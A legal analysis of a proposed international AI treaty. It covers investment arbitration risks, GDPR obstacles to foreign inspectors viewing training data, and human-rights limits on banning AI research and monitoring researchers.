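The best-known test of how arbitrators treat a government that damages a foreign business to protect the public was a dispute over tobacco regulation. Uruguay allowed only one variant of each cigarette brand, so that shops could not sell "light" versions beside the standard ones, and required health warnings on 80 percent of the front and back of each packet. Philip Morris sued in 2010 under a treaty between Switzerland and Uruguay, asking for about $22 million. In 2016 the arbitrators rejected the entire claim.

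The arbitrators first asked whether the company had lost substantially all the value of its investment, and found that its Uruguayan business was still profitable. They added that a state does not expropriate property when it regulates in good faith, without discrimination and in proportion to its aim of protecting the public. Uruguay had made no specific promise to keep its tobacco rules unchanged. It also did not have to run its own scientific studies, because it could rely on evidence gathered under the World Health Organization's tobacco convention.

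Like the tobacco convention, an AI treaty could show that many governments had examined the danger and agreed on a response. But the evidence behind it would be weaker than the evidence against tobacco, which already kills millions of people a year. The start-up with no business left would also pass the first stage of the reasoning, where Philip Morris failed.

One arbitrator, Gary Born, dissented over the single-variant rule. The tobacco convention did not require it, and Born thought Uruguay had adopted it with too little study. A government that imposed a stricter training cap than the AI treaty required could face the same criticism.

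Arbitrators can also accept a security argument for only part of a measure. In *CC/Devas v. India* (2016), India cancelled a contract for satellite spectrum. The majority accepted the security argument for the 60 percent of the spectrum that India needed for military and similar uses, but found that India owed compensation for the rest. If a government confined chips for safety reasons and then reserved some of them for a national AI company, it could expect a similar split.

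Defending a claim can be expensive even for a state that wins. Uruguay spent about $10 million on its defence and recovered $7 million. A small state facing claims from several AI companies at once might weaken its rules to avoid the legal costs.

### Protecting secrets and limiting claims

Negotiators could remove much of the conflict over source code by extending the draft's on-site rule to model checkpoints. The treaty body would test models on secure machines at the developer's site and take away only the results. Chemical weapons inspectors already work under detailed confidentiality rules, and an AI treaty could add criminal penalties for leaks and a fund to compensate companies harmed by them. The fund matters because international organisations usually have immunity from lawsuits, which would leave a company able to sue only its host government.

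On-site review protects files better than ideas, because an inspector can memorise a training method that takes a few lines to write down, and penalties can't remove that knowledge. Inspectors from a neutral country would reduce the danger, but Scher and colleagues involve American and Chinese officials because neither government would trust another party's findings.

Members whose trade agreements with each other include source code clauses could agree to treat an inspection under the AI treaty as an inspection by their own regulators. For investment claims, they could copy Article 29.5 of the CPTPP, which lets a government block investor arbitration over its tobacco controls. A similar rule for training limits and chip inspections should probably not cover the seizure of hardware, because that is where investors have the strongest case for compensation.

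Neither change would affect investors from states outside the AI treaty. A member could end its investment treaties with those states, but many such treaties protect existing investments for ten or twenty years after they end, so a data centre built before the AI treaty could stay protected long after its chips were obsolete.

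## Could foreign inspectors lawfully see personal data used in training?

Most language models learn partly from text about real people, so inspecting a training run can mean showing personal data to foreign officials. Article IV of the 2025 draft agreement by Scher and colleagues requires the report on every run above 10^22 operations to include "all training data", and the draft gives treaty staff access to that data. American and Chinese inspectors must also approve the run in writing, and would probably want to see the data first.

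Suppose a European company wants to train a language model at a data centre in Frankfurt. An American official, a Chinese official and two employees of the treaty body arrive to review the training data, which the company collected from public websites. The data includes names, email addresses, court reports and posts in which people describe their illnesses.

Nobody could read all of the training data. By a common rule of thumb, developers use about 20 tokens (word fragments) for each parameter, and training takes about six operations per parameter per token. A run of 10^22 operations would therefore train a model with 9 billion parameters on about 180 billion tokens, or roughly 135 billion words. A person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need about a thousand years to read them. The inspectors would have to search the data by computer and read samples.

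The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied in the EU since 2018, covers information about any identifiable living person, even if that information is already public. Because the GDPR is EU legislation rather than a treaty with the United States or China, a clash between it and an AI treaty would not be a conflict between two treaties. Under Article 27 of the Vienna Convention, a state cannot use its internal law as an excuse for breaking a treaty, but European courts would still apply the GDPR to the company in Frankfurt.

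### Is looking at data a transfer?

The GDPR sets extra conditions for transferring personal data out of the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), but it does not define a transfer. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, has filled in the definition. Under the EDPB's *Guidelines 05/2021 on the Interplay between the application of Article 3* (2023), a transfer has three elements:

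1. The GDPR applies to the exporter's handling of the data.
2. The exporter discloses the data to another organisation or makes it available.
3. The recipient is in a country outside the area, or is an international organisation.

The company in Frankfurt clearly meets the first condition. It probably meets the second too, because the guidelines treat remote viewing on a screen as making data available. The third is easily met if the inspectors are the treaty body's staff, because an international organisation counts wherever it is. Showing them the data is therefore a transfer even if they never leave Germany.

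The American and Chinese officials are a harder case, because they are in Frankfurt and the guidelines require other recipients to be "geographically in a third country". The recipient is probably the agency that sent each official, which would meet this requirement, although the company could argue that the data never left Europe. In one of the EDPB's examples, an employee of a Polish company opens its files during a business trip abroad, and this is not a transfer because the employee is part of the company. By the same logic, an American inspector is part of an agency in Washington.

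Even if letting inspectors view the data were not a transfer, the company would still have to follow the GDPR's general rules on security and lawful use. Under the guidelines, a company may have to abandon an operation because of the risk of excessive access by a foreign government, even without a transfer. European regulators could still act against the company for showing the data to treaty staff, even if the staff themselves had immunity.

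### A legal basis for showing the data

Any use of personal data needs a legal basis under Article 6 of the GDPR, in addition to the conditions for transfers. An AI treaty could supply that basis. According to the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2024 on Article 48 GDPR* (2025), a company can rely on a legal obligation if an international agreement requires private companies to answer direct requests for data from foreign authorities. If the agreement only permits disclosure, the company may be able to rely on a task in the public interest, provided EU or national law sets out that task.

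Posts about illnesses need a stronger justification, because Article 9 of the GDPR gives special protection to data about health, religion, ethnic origin and political opinions. A law allowing inspectors to see such data would normally have to serve a substantial public interest and include specific safeguards. Preventing an AI catastrophe is clearly a substantial public interest, but it is harder to explain why inspectors need to know which forum user has epilepsy.

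Germany could not avoid these rules just by calling the inspection a matter of national security. In 2020, in cases about telephone and internet records, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that EU law applies when a government makes private companies hand over data, even for security purposes.

### Adequacy decisions and Schrems II

The simplest basis for a transfer is an adequacy decision under Article 45, in which the European Commission finds that a recipient's data protection is essentially equivalent to the EU's. The Commission has made no such decision for China. Its 2023 decision for the United States covers only companies that have signed up to a set of privacy rules, not government inspectors.

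The Court of Justice struck down an earlier American arrangement, the Privacy Shield, in *Schrems II* in July 2020. Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, had complained about Facebook sending data from Ireland to the United States. The court found that American surveillance programmes were not limited to what was strictly necessary, and that Europeans had no effective way to challenge them. The United States had appointed an ombudsperson to hear complaints, but the ombudsperson belonged to the State Department and could not issue decisions that bound the intelligence agencies.

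The Court left standard data transfer contracts in place, but required companies to check whether the recipient's country would respect them. If protection falls short and nothing can make up for it, the transfer has to stop.

The Frankfurt inspection would be harder to defend than Facebook's transfers because the recipient would be a foreign government. The danger in *Schrems II* was that intelligence agencies would obtain data from a private company. Under Article X of the draft, the American and Chinese verification efforts also "build upon" their intelligence services.

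In May 2025 Ireland's data protection regulator fined TikTok €530 million, mostly because staff in China could view European users' data remotely and the company had not shown that the data had protection there equivalent to that in the EU. TikTok said it would appeal.

The European Patent Organisation is a more promising precedent for the treaty body. On 15 July 2025 it became the first international organisation to receive an adequacy decision from the Commission (McGrath and Campinos, 2025, *Joint statement by Michael McGrath and António Campinos*). Inside Privacy's *Adequacy Decision for the European Patent Organisation* explains that companies can now send personal data to the organisation without adding contractual safeguards.

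The patent body got that decision because of its own data protection rules. According to SCL's *EDPB holds recent plenary including opinion on UK adequacy decision*, the regulators found those rules largely aligned with EU law, including on individual rights. An AI treaty body could adopt similar rules, but it would struggle to get the same decision as long as it was required to pass everything it learned to the US and Chinese governments.

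### Safeguards, foreign orders and exceptions

Without an adequacy decision, the treaty itself can supply the safeguards, because Article 46 allows transfers under a binding and enforceable agreement between public authorities. The EDPB's separate guidelines on such agreements cover transfers to international organisations as well as to foreign governments. The exporter in Frankfurt is a private company, but under the guidance on Article 48, an agreement may also provide for direct cooperation between companies and foreign authorities.

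Article 48 of the GDPR applies when a foreign court or authority orders a company to disclose personal data. The order is enforceable in the EU only if it is based on an international agreement with the EU or a member state. The AI treaty would qualify if Germany or the EU had joined. But Article 48 contains no safeguards, and the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) notes that a treaty can create a duty to disclose data without providing a valid ground for transferring it. If the AI treaty did this, a company would have to show inspectors personal data that the GDPR did not allow it to transfer.

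Article 48 is meant to stop foreign orders from taking direct effect in Europe, but it refers to authorities "of a third country" and does not mention international organisations such as the treaty body. The other transfer rules would still apply to the body's requests.

As a last resort, Article 49 allows transfers that are necessary for important reasons of public interest, if EU or national law recognises that interest. Regulators have accepted that a shared aim in an international agreement can help to show this recognition. The exception might cover an emergency inspection after inspectors found evidence of a secret training run, but it fits routine inspections badly. Under Article IV every large run would need a review, and the EDPB's *Recommendations 01/2020* warn that such exceptions cannot become "the rule" in practice.

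### What the Canadian case demands of a treaty

The EU cannot solve the problem simply by signing a treaty that permits the inspection. In 2014 it signed an agreement with Canada under which airlines would send Canadian authorities passengers' itineraries, payment information, contact details and other data to help detect terrorists and serious criminals. The European Parliament asked the Court of Justice to check the text before giving its approval.

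In Opinion 1/15, issued in July 2017, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the EU could not conclude the agreement as it stood. According to the Court's *Press Release No 84/17* (2017), the systematic transfer of all passengers' data was permissible in essence, but several provisions violated fundamental rights. Verfassungsblog's *Data Protection, Data Transfers, and International Agreements* (2017) noted that the Court had never before tested a draft international agreement against the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

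The first half of the ruling helps an AI treaty, because it means large-scale transfers for a serious security purpose are not unlawful in themselves. The table shows how the Court's objections would apply to the 2025 draft.

| What the Court required | What the 2025 draft provides | A version more likely to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Clear and precise categories of data | All training data, plus any other documents the treaty body requests | A closed list, such as sources, quantities and random samples |
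| A precise and solid reason for transferring sensitive data | Access logging according to sensitivity, but no exclusions | Software removes health and similar data before anyone looks |
| Storage only while there is a continuing need | No removal of data from the site, but no time limit on keeping inspectors' reports | Fixed dates for deleting any report that names people |
| Onward sharing only with countries that the EU has approved or made an agreement with | Everything the treaty body receives goes to the United States and China | Only conclusions leave the site |
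| Notice to individuals and access to a court | Neither | Public notice and a tribunal that can hear complaints |
| Independent supervision | Oversight by the Executive Council | A data protection supervisor whom the Council cannot instruct |

The Court also objected to Canada keeping every traveller's data after they had left the country. It accepted five years' retention, but only for passengers who still appeared to pose a risk. AI inspectors would have even less reason to keep data about individuals, because they would not be investigating the people in the training set.

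If the Court gives a negative opinion, the agreement cannot enter into force unless the parties amend it or the member states change the EU's founding treaties. The EU and Canada signed a revised text in October 2024, ten years after the first. Scher and colleagues want members to declare their chip clusters within 120 days, so a similar delay would be a serious problem. European negotiators would benefit from involving data protection lawyers from the start.

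If the Court found the fault only after the EU had joined, the EU could still be bound internationally by a treaty that conflicted with its own law. In 2006 the Court annulled the EU's approval of an earlier passenger data agreement with the United States because the approval rested on the wrong legal basis. The EU was still bound internationally until its notice of termination took effect, so the Court left the approval in force for four months. Under Article XV of the 2025 draft, leaving takes twelve months and requires the departing member to give up or disable its covered chip clusters.

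Germany could not avoid these requirements by joining the AI treaty on its own. The GDPR preserves member states' transfer agreements only if they date from before 24 May 2016 and complied with EU law then. According to a statement reproduced on Civile.it, the regulators also want governments to review international agreements in light of the GDPR and *Schrems II*.

### Do the draft's own safeguards work?

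Scher and colleagues would apply the same safeguards to training data as to training code. Access would be supervised, no data could be removed, and the site would log who viewed it. The commentary lists personal identifiers, health information and banking records among the data these rules should protect. A footnote adds that checks on chip use should be as narrow as possible, so that the treaty body does not see sensitive user data.

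These measures would reduce the risk of leaks but would not limit what foreign governments learn. According to regulatory guidance quoted in the National Law Review, contractual and organisational measures alone will generally not solve the problem of access by public authorities. For example, an inspector whose access is logged could still remember a dissident's name.

Article X of the draft makes this worse because the treaty body must provide "all information it receives or generates" to the United States and China, and it "does not filter or withhold information". If an inspector's report quotes a post by a Chinese exile living in Berlin, the body has to pass the report to China.

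The two articles can reasonably be reconciled, but the Court in Luxembourg would be unlikely to accept a safeguard that depended on a disputed interpretation. Data that stays in the building arguably never reaches the treaty body, so the body has only its conclusions to pass on. On this reading, the more specific rule on training data in Article IV limits the general duty in Article X. This fits another paragraph of Article X, which requires challenge inspectors to report only what is relevant to the agreement, but the express ban on filtering counts against it.

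Article VII raises a separate problem because it allows the treaty body to rerun a data centre's declared workloads to check the operator's description of them. If the chips were running a chatbot, the workload would consist of its users' conversations. The draft provides less intrusive checks for some sites, based on national security and how likely the site is to be doing AI work, so a military data centre would qualify but a company running a medical chatbot might not.

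A European government could obey both the GDPR and Article IV by banning every training run that needed a report, since the duty to show data arises only when somebody wants to train. There would then be no conflict on the narrow test. But the ban would put European developers at a disadvantage, because they would have to stay below 10^22 operations while American and Chinese companies could use up to a hundred times as much computation. It would also not resolve any conflict between the GDPR and Article VII, which applies to existing models as well.

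### The same inspection in the United States and China

Now suppose the Chinese official visits a data centre in Texas. *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025), a Justice Department rule published in the Federal Register, restricts China's access to large quantities of Americans' sensitive data. China is one of six "countries of concern", along with Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. The thresholds range from more than 100 people for genetic data to more than 100,000 for ordinary identifiers, such as names linked to device numbers. A large collection of web data could easily exceed some of these thresholds.

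The DOJ's data security rule may not apply to a compulsory inspection. FTI Consulting's *The DOJ’s Data Security Program* describes the transactions covered by the rule as data brokerage, and vendor, employment and investment agreements. A compulsory inspection is none of these, because the company is not selling the data or hiring the inspector.

If the rule did apply, the AI treaty would probably trigger an exemption from it. The regulations reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Title 28* exempt transactions required or authorised by an international agreement to which the United States is a party. Their examples include agreements on customs, criminal investigations, taxation and scientific cooperation, several of them with China. The list is not exhaustive, so the rule would not have to be changed to cover a new AI treaty. CustomsMobile's *Subpart E—Exempt Transactions* shows that the exemption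 was still in the regulations in spring 2026.

On paper, an American official at a data centre in Shanghai would face stricter rules. Article 36 of China's Data Security Law of 2021 forbids organisations in China to give data stored there to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official approval. Article 41 of the Personal Information Protection Law, from the same year, sets a similar rule. Companies also need a government security assessment before exporting "important data" or, under rules from 2024, the personal information of more than a million people in a year. Chinese regulators treat access from abroad as an export even if the files stay in China, but it is less clear whether viewing them on site counts.

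Chinese law also provides for treaties. Article 38 of the Personal Information Protection Law lets companies follow the data export conditions in an agreement that China has joined, and Article 41 requires the authorities to handle foreign requests for data under such agreements or on the basis of reciprocity. Because the government also controls the approvals, China's data laws would not stop an inspection that Beijing wanted, though officials could find plenty of reasons in them to delay it if Beijing changed its mind.

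The United States and China could therefore remove most of their own legal obstacles by joining the treaty, but European governments could not. The states sending inspectors would face fewer constraints at home than the states receiving them. Negotiators could avoid a separate regime for Europe by applying the stricter European standard at every site, which would also protect American and Chinese citizens from each other's officials.

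### Convention 108+

The Council of Europe's Convention 108, a data protection treaty from 1981, could also conflict with an AI treaty. It has more than 50 parties, including Argentina, Mexico and Senegal, but not the United States or China. A 2018 protocol would update it to a version called Convention 108+, but by late 2025 the protocol did not have the 38 ratifications it needed to take effect among the states that had accepted it.

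Convention 108+ requires an appropriate level of protection before data goes to a country outside the convention, and a legally binding agreement can provide it. The convention also allows transfers for important public interests if the law provides for them and they are necessary and proportionate in a democratic society. These rules are similar to the GDPR's but less detailed, so an AI treaty that satisfied the Court of Justice would almost certainly satisfy them too. The unfiltered sharing in the 2025 draft would be difficult to defend under either the convention or the GDPR.

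### Non-personal data and model weights

The GDPR does not apply to data that has no connection to an identifiable person, such as factory measurements or mathematical proofs. No general treaty protects such data from foreign inspectors, though trade secret law may protect its owner. The EU's Data Act of 2023 partly fills this gap by requiring cloud providers to prevent foreign governments from unlawfully accessing non-personal data in the EU. That duty would not cover a developer that kept its data on its own machines. The American rule is broader in one respect, because it covers bulk sensitive data even after a company has anonymized it.

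It is harder to say whether a model's weights contain personal data. In July 2024 the Hamburg data protection authority argued that they do not, because a language model stores statistical relationships between word fragments rather than records about people. But Nicholas Carlini and colleagues have recovered more than 600 memorised passages from OpenAI's GPT-2, some containing names, phone numbers and email addresses.

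European regulators said in a December 2024 opinion that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting that data from it, deliberately or by accident, is insignificant. Regulators have to decide this case by case, so two models of the same size could have different legal status.

Whether a model's weights contain personal data matters more than the argument about on-site viewing, because the treaty body can demand checkpoints of the weights. If the weights contain personal data, handing them over is plainly a transfer, and the duty to share everything would extend that transfer to the United States and China. If they do not, the GDPR does not restrict handing them over, even though they are the most valuable product of the training run.

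### Inspections that avoid the conflict

Inspectors need to know how much data a training run uses, where it came from and whether it trains the model for something dangerous, such as automating AI research, but they seldom need to know whom it mentions. The company could run the inspectors' search software on its own machines and release only aggregate figures, such as the share of the data that is research on training methods. These figures are not personal data if no one can trace them to individuals.

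The company would also have to prove that it had not swapped the data. Before the inspection, it could give the inspectors a cryptographic hash of the whole dataset, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character. The inspectors could use the hash to confirm that the company searched the same files it later used for training, without learning anything useful from it about the people in the data.

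Inspectors could then check the results by choosing documents at random. If a fraction p of the documents is prohibited, the chance that a random sample of n documents includes at least one of them is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For a 95 percent chance of finding one, inspectors would need a sample of about 300 documents if 1 percent are prohibited, and about 3,000 if 0.1 percent are. A German official could remove names and health details from samples of that size before anyone else saw them, but not from 180 billion tokens. Random samples would miss prohibited documents if only a few were hidden in a very large set, so the automated search would still have to cover everything.

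Removing names may not make the samples anonymous. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the Court of Justice accepted that data without names can be personal for the organisation that holds the key linking it to people, but not for a recipient who cannot realistically identify anyone. An intelligence service can often work out who wrote a distinctive post by searching for it online, so the official would also have to remove or rewrite revealing passages.

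The United States and China might suspect the German official of hiding evidence. Inspectors could check by adding some of their own documents to the samples and seeing whether the official removed only what the rules allowed. They could also test models at the developer's site, which would keep any personal data in the weights from leaving and help protect trade secrets. Article X would then need a sentence exempting training data, user data and model weights from the duty to share everything with the United States and China.

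## Would research bans and monitoring of researchers violate human rights?

Suppose a computer scientist at a Dutch university discovers how to train language models with a tenth of the usual computation, and the Netherlands has joined a treaty modelled on the 2025 draft agreement by Scher and colleagues. Article VIII of the draft restricts training methods that would "dramatically reduce the computational resources required" for general-purpose AI. If the treaty body classifies the scientist's method as prohibited, the Dutch government must stop the scientist from publishing it or teaching it to students. Article IX adds penalties, interviews by American and Chinese officials and employment monitoring.

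Almost every state has promised to respect the rights that these measures affect. Governments may restrict most of those rights if they can justify doing so. For the Netherlands, the AI treaty would therefore conflict with human rights treaties only if it required a restriction that the Dutch government could not justify under human rights law.

### The rights and their limits

The main global human rights rules are in two United Nations treaties from 1966. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR) protects freedoms such as speech and privacy, while the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights (ICESCR) covers matters such as work and science. The European Convention on Human Rights binds 46 states, and individuals can bring cases against them before the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg.

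| Provision | What it protects | When a government may limit it |
|---|---|---|
| ICCPR, Article 17 | Privacy, home and correspondence | When the interference is lawful and not arbitrary |
| ICCPR, Article 19 | Holding opinions; seeking, receiving and sharing information and ideas | Never for opinions; for expression, by law and where necessary for others' rights, national security, public order, health or morals |
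| ICESCR, Article 15(3) | The freedom that scientific research needs | By law, in a way compatible with the right, and only to promote general welfare in a democratic society |
| European Convention, Article 8 | Private life, home and correspondence | By law, where necessary in a democratic society for aims such as national security |
| European Convention, Article 10 | Expression, including scientific publication | By law, where necessary in a democratic society for a similar list of aims |

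Of the two covenants, the United States has ratified only the ICCPR and China only the ICESCR. Neither country lets individuals complain to the UN committees that oversee them. A researcher in Boston could still sue under the US Constitution, but one in Shanghai would have almost no independent body to turn to.

The committees publish general comments, which explain how they interpret the covenants. The UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 34* (2011) counts teaching as a form of expression and protects opinions absolutely, including scientific ones. A government may therefore restrict a researcher's experiments but may not punish the researcher for believing that superintelligence would be good.

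Under the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights' *General comment No. 25* (2020), freedom of research includes choosing the aims and methods of one's work and cooperating with colleagues abroad. In principle, scientists have a right to publish their results, and a government that limits the content of research bears "a strict burden of justification". The comment is not binding, as *Innovating in uncharted terrain* (Mazibrada, Plozza and Porsdam Mann) points out, so a Dutch judge could take a more lenient view of such limits.

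### Barring the scientist from publishing

A court would first ask whether the ban had a clear basis in law. The rule must be precise enough for people to know what they may do, and the UN Human Rights Committee does not accept laws that give officials unfettered discretion. The draft's general formula, research that would "materially advance toward ASI", does not meet this standard well, because experts disagree about what would lead to superintelligence. However, the draft lets researchers ask the treaty body's Research Controls division what the ban covers.

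A detailed list of banned techniques would be clearer, but it would reveal which techniques work. Negotiators could instead define the ban by results, for example by covering any method that cuts the computation needed for training by more than half. Researchers often cannot predict such a result, so their duty to keep the method secret would have to begin when they discovered the result.

The ban's aim would raise few problems under human rights law. Preventing a catastrophe counts as protecting national security, public order and other people's rights under the ICCPR, and as promoting general welfare under the ICESCR.

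The government would then have to show that the ban was necessary. It could start by pointing out that sixteen H100 chips, the largest cluster that the draft leaves unmonitored, would need about two years to reach the training ceiling, but could produce an equally capable model in about ten weeks with the scientist's method. Single discoveries have had effects of this size before. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2. Once such a method was public, nobody could withdraw it, and the treaty's limits on hardware would be weaker everywhere.

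The scientist would reply that the paper is several steps away from any disaster, whereas restrictions on expression must relate directly to the need that justifies them. Somebody would still have to obtain chips, combine the method with others and train a dangerous system, and nobody knows how much computation that takes. Another team might find the method within a year anyway, and meanwhile the ban would keep cheaper training from hospitals and poorer countries.

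Even a necessary ban must be proportionate, which means the government should choose the least restrictive measure that works. It could refuse to fund such research, delay a paper's publication, or allow a version without the working details. It could also rely on voluntary restraint. In 1975, biologists meeting at Asilomar in California agreed on guidelines that ruled out some especially dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA. Voluntary restraint is less reliable in AI, where a company may gain billions by ignoring such guidelines.

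In a similar case in 2012, the Dutch government made Ron Fouchier, a virologist in Rotterdam, apply for an export licence before publishing experiments that had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. It granted the licence. A Dutch court upheld the requirement in 2013, but in 2015 an appeal court set that judgment aside on procedural grounds, without deciding whether the requirement was lawful.

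The Strasbourg court has protected unpopular science. In *Hertel v. Switzerland* (1998), it found that Swiss courts had violated Article 10 by barring Hans Hertel, a retired scientist, from saying that microwaved food was dangerous to health. However, Hertel was expressing an opinion about a danger, while the Dutch scientist wants to publish working instructions. A court could well uphold a ban on the instructions if the government had shown the tenfold effect, reviewed the ban regularly and let the scientist publish the rest, including any criticism of the ban.

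A ban on teaching would be harder to defend because Article VIII does not clearly exempt methods that are already public. In the 1991 *Spycatcher* case, the European Court of Human Rights accepted that Britain could temporarily stop newspapers from printing a former intelligence officer's claims. But it found that the order became unlawful once the officer's book was on sale in the United States, because the claims were no longer secret. A professor who teaches the transformer from a textbook could likewise argue that the material is already public.

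### Nuclear secrecy and the Progressive case

American nuclear law offers the closest precedent for the research ban. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about how to make nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone produces it, even if that person has never worked for the government. Lawyers call such information "born secret".

In 1979 the political magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish an article by the journalist Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had pieced the design together from public sources and interviews. The government sued, and Judge Robert Warren ordered the magazine not to publish. Warren recognised that a mistaken ban would be a serious loss of liberty, but he thought that mistakenly allowing publication could contribute to a nuclear war that left nobody able to exercise their rights.

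About six months later, a newspaper in Madison printed a letter containing similar information. The government dropped the case, and Morland's article appeared. The Supreme Court therefore never decided whether the "born secret" rule violates the First Amendment, the US Constitution's guarantee of free speech.

Warren's reasoning would apply almost unchanged to an AI training method, but what happened next supports the scientist. The secret came out because other people could work it out too, and no disaster followed, perhaps partly because a hydrogen bomb also needs plutonium or enriched uranium and a large industrial effort. A company that owns a data centre already has the expensive part, so a leaked training method could be more useful to it than Morland's article was to any government.

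In a later dispute over computer code, the mathematician Daniel Bernstein needed a licence under 1990s American export rules to publish an encryption program. In 1999 a federal appeals panel held that the rules violated the First Amendment because they gave officials almost unlimited discretion, without firm deadlines or adequate court review. The court withdrew the ruling so that more judges could rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing. An AI research ban with these faults would invite similar objections.

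Joining a treaty would not free the American government from these constitutional limits. In *Reid v. Covert* (1957), the Supreme Court held that no international agreement can do so.

### Penalties when the rules change overnight

The Netherlands could not punish the scientist for posting the paper on Monday if the treaty body's Director-General used the thirty-day emergency power to ban the method on Tuesday. Article 15 of the ICCPR and Article 7 of the European Convention forbid retroactive criminal punishment, even in a national emergency.

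Punishing someone who posted the method on Wednesday would be lawful only if that person could have known about the change. The Dutch government would have to publish the change at once, and Dutch criminal law would have to refer clearly to the treaty body's list. It would be safer for criminal penalties to begin only after the Executive Council had confirmed the ban and the government had published it. During the thirty days, the government could still order researchers to withhold a paper and fine those who refused.

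Drug control shows how an outdated treaty list can hinder research. The UN drug conventions classify some substances as harmful and medically useless, which has made them difficult to study. The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights found that some of these classifications had too little scientific support, and cited credible evidence that cannabis can treat certain epilepsies. It said that research bans under the conventions must meet the usual test and that states should revise their policies regularly, but it did not ask states to abandon the conventions. States could reconcile an AI treaty with the ICESCR in the same way if the treaty let them lift restrictions that were no longer justified. Under the 2025 draft, states could not lift restrictions on their own, because the treaty body decides what is prohibited.

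The draft requires penalties to be proportionate but strong enough to deter. Scher and colleagues' commentary says penalties may need to be severe, and mentions prison terms under the Atomic Energy Act and the harsher punishments for treason. A footnote suggests that members might explore extending the definition of crimes against humanity to cover researchers who deliberately try to build superintelligence. Such a charge might suit the head of a secret project with 100,000 chips, but it would be grossly excessive for a doctoral student who posted a training method online. Long prison sentences could also deter people from permitted work that is close to what is banned, such as medical AI.

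### Interviews and employment monitoring

Interviews and monitoring restrict privacy more than they restrict speech. A government may question people who know about dangerous technology, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency already interview the operators of nuclear sites. The draft does not specify whether AI researchers would have to answer questions.

If inspectors compelled researchers to answer questions, prosecutors could not freely use the answers. In *Saunders v. United Kingdom* (1996), government inspectors had used legal powers to make a company director answer questions about a takeover, and prosecutors later read his answers to a jury. The European Court of Human Rights found that using the answers at trial violated his right not to incriminate himself. Members of an AI treaty could solve the problem by promising never to use compelled answers as evidence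 against the person who gave them. Researchers would also tell inspectors more if their answers could not be used against them.

The draft lets a researcher's home state oversee an interview to prevent misconduct, but it does not require oversight or provide a lawyer. It should require oversight and provide a lawyer, especially when the researcher is a Chinese or American citizen working in Europe and their own government sends the interviewer.

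Whether employment monitoring would violate human rights depends heavily on how many people it covers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and tens of millions may have basic technical knowledge of AI. A court might accept a register of a few hundred specialists with rare skills, but it would be much more sceptical of one that covered every conference attendee.

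Under Article IX, the treaty body could monitor people who have worked on restricted topics and people in "adjacent areas", which the draft does not define. In *Rotaru v. Romania* (2000), the European Court of Human Rights found a violation because Romanian law let the intelligence service keep files on people without limiting what it could record, about whom or for how long. An AI treaty would need to set such limits. Under the ICCPR, people should also be able to find out which authorities hold data about them and have errors corrected. It would be reasonable to withhold this information during an active investigation, but not to keep the whole register secret permanently.

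The research ban could also end specialists' careers. In *Sidabras and Džiautas v. Lithuania* (2004), the Strasbourg court ruled against a law that barred former KGB officers from many private-sector jobs for ten years. Article IX would only monitor researchers' jobs, but Article VIII would ban much of the research they trained to do. A gentler approach could follow the International Science and Technology Center, a precedent cited in the draft's commentary. Founded in 1994, it gave former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work so that they would have less reason to sell their skills elsewhere.

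Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could abuse the tracking of researchers, but they think the alternative is worse because a few people who controlled superintelligence could gain unrivalled power over everyone else. That is a reason to have an AI treaty, but not a reason to think a safe one must omit lawyers, time limits or the correction of false records.

### Could the right to life require such measures?

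Supporters of the treaty can also rely on human rights law. Article 6 of the ICCPR and Article 2 of the European Convention protect the right to life, and both can require governments to act against serious dangers. *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004) concerned a methane explosion that killed 39 people at a rubbish tip in Istanbul, two years after experts had warned the authorities of the danger. The European Court of Human Rights held that Turkey had violated the right to life by failing to act. A government that ignored warnings about AI might face the same accusation.

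Scientific uncertainty would not necessarily excuse the government. In *Cannavacciuolo v. Italy* (2025), a case about decades of illegal waste dumping near Naples, the European Court of Human Rights held that Italy had a duty to protect residents even without certainty about how the pollution had affected each person's health. But the waste had already been dumped and the general risk was well known, whereas experts still disagree about whether advanced AI would escape human control.

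Climate law is a closer comparison because the harm is mostly in the future. In 2024, in a case brought by older Swiss women, the European Court of Human Rights found that Switzerland had done too little about climate change. It relied on the right to private and family life and did not decide whether Switzerland had also violated the right to life. The court required serious targets but left the government wide freedom to choose how to meet them. By the same logic, the right to life might require a government to take AI risk seriously, but it would hardly require it to interview researchers.

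The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights says that new technologies such as AI need global regulation, and it supports precaution against harm that threatens life or is irreversible. But it considers precaution more controversial for research itself than for products. In disputed cases, it wants the public to learn about the risks and take part in deciding whether to accept them. A treaty body that kept its reasons secret would make such public participation almost impossible.

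Governments can also suspend some rights during an emergency that threatens the life of the nation. This power might support a short ban after the discovery of a secret superintelligence project. It is a poor basis for a standing treaty, because an emergency measure should end with the emergency, and Scher and colleagues expect their agreement to last for decades.

### When another treaty orders the violation

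If the ban failed the test, the Dutch government might argue that the AI treaty had left it no choice. European courts have heard this argument several times but have never fully accepted it.

*Bosphorus v. Ireland* (2005) concerned Ireland's seizure of an aircraft that a Turkish company had leased from Yugoslavia's national airline. A European Community regulation, based on UN sanctions, required the seizure. The European Court of Human Rights held that states remain responsible for what they do to meet their obligations to an international organisation. However, it presumes that a state has respected the European Convention if the organisation protects rights in an equivalent way and the state had no discretion. The Community had courts and recognised fundamental rights, so Ireland won. Applicants can rebut the presumption by showing that the protection was manifestly deficient in their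 case.

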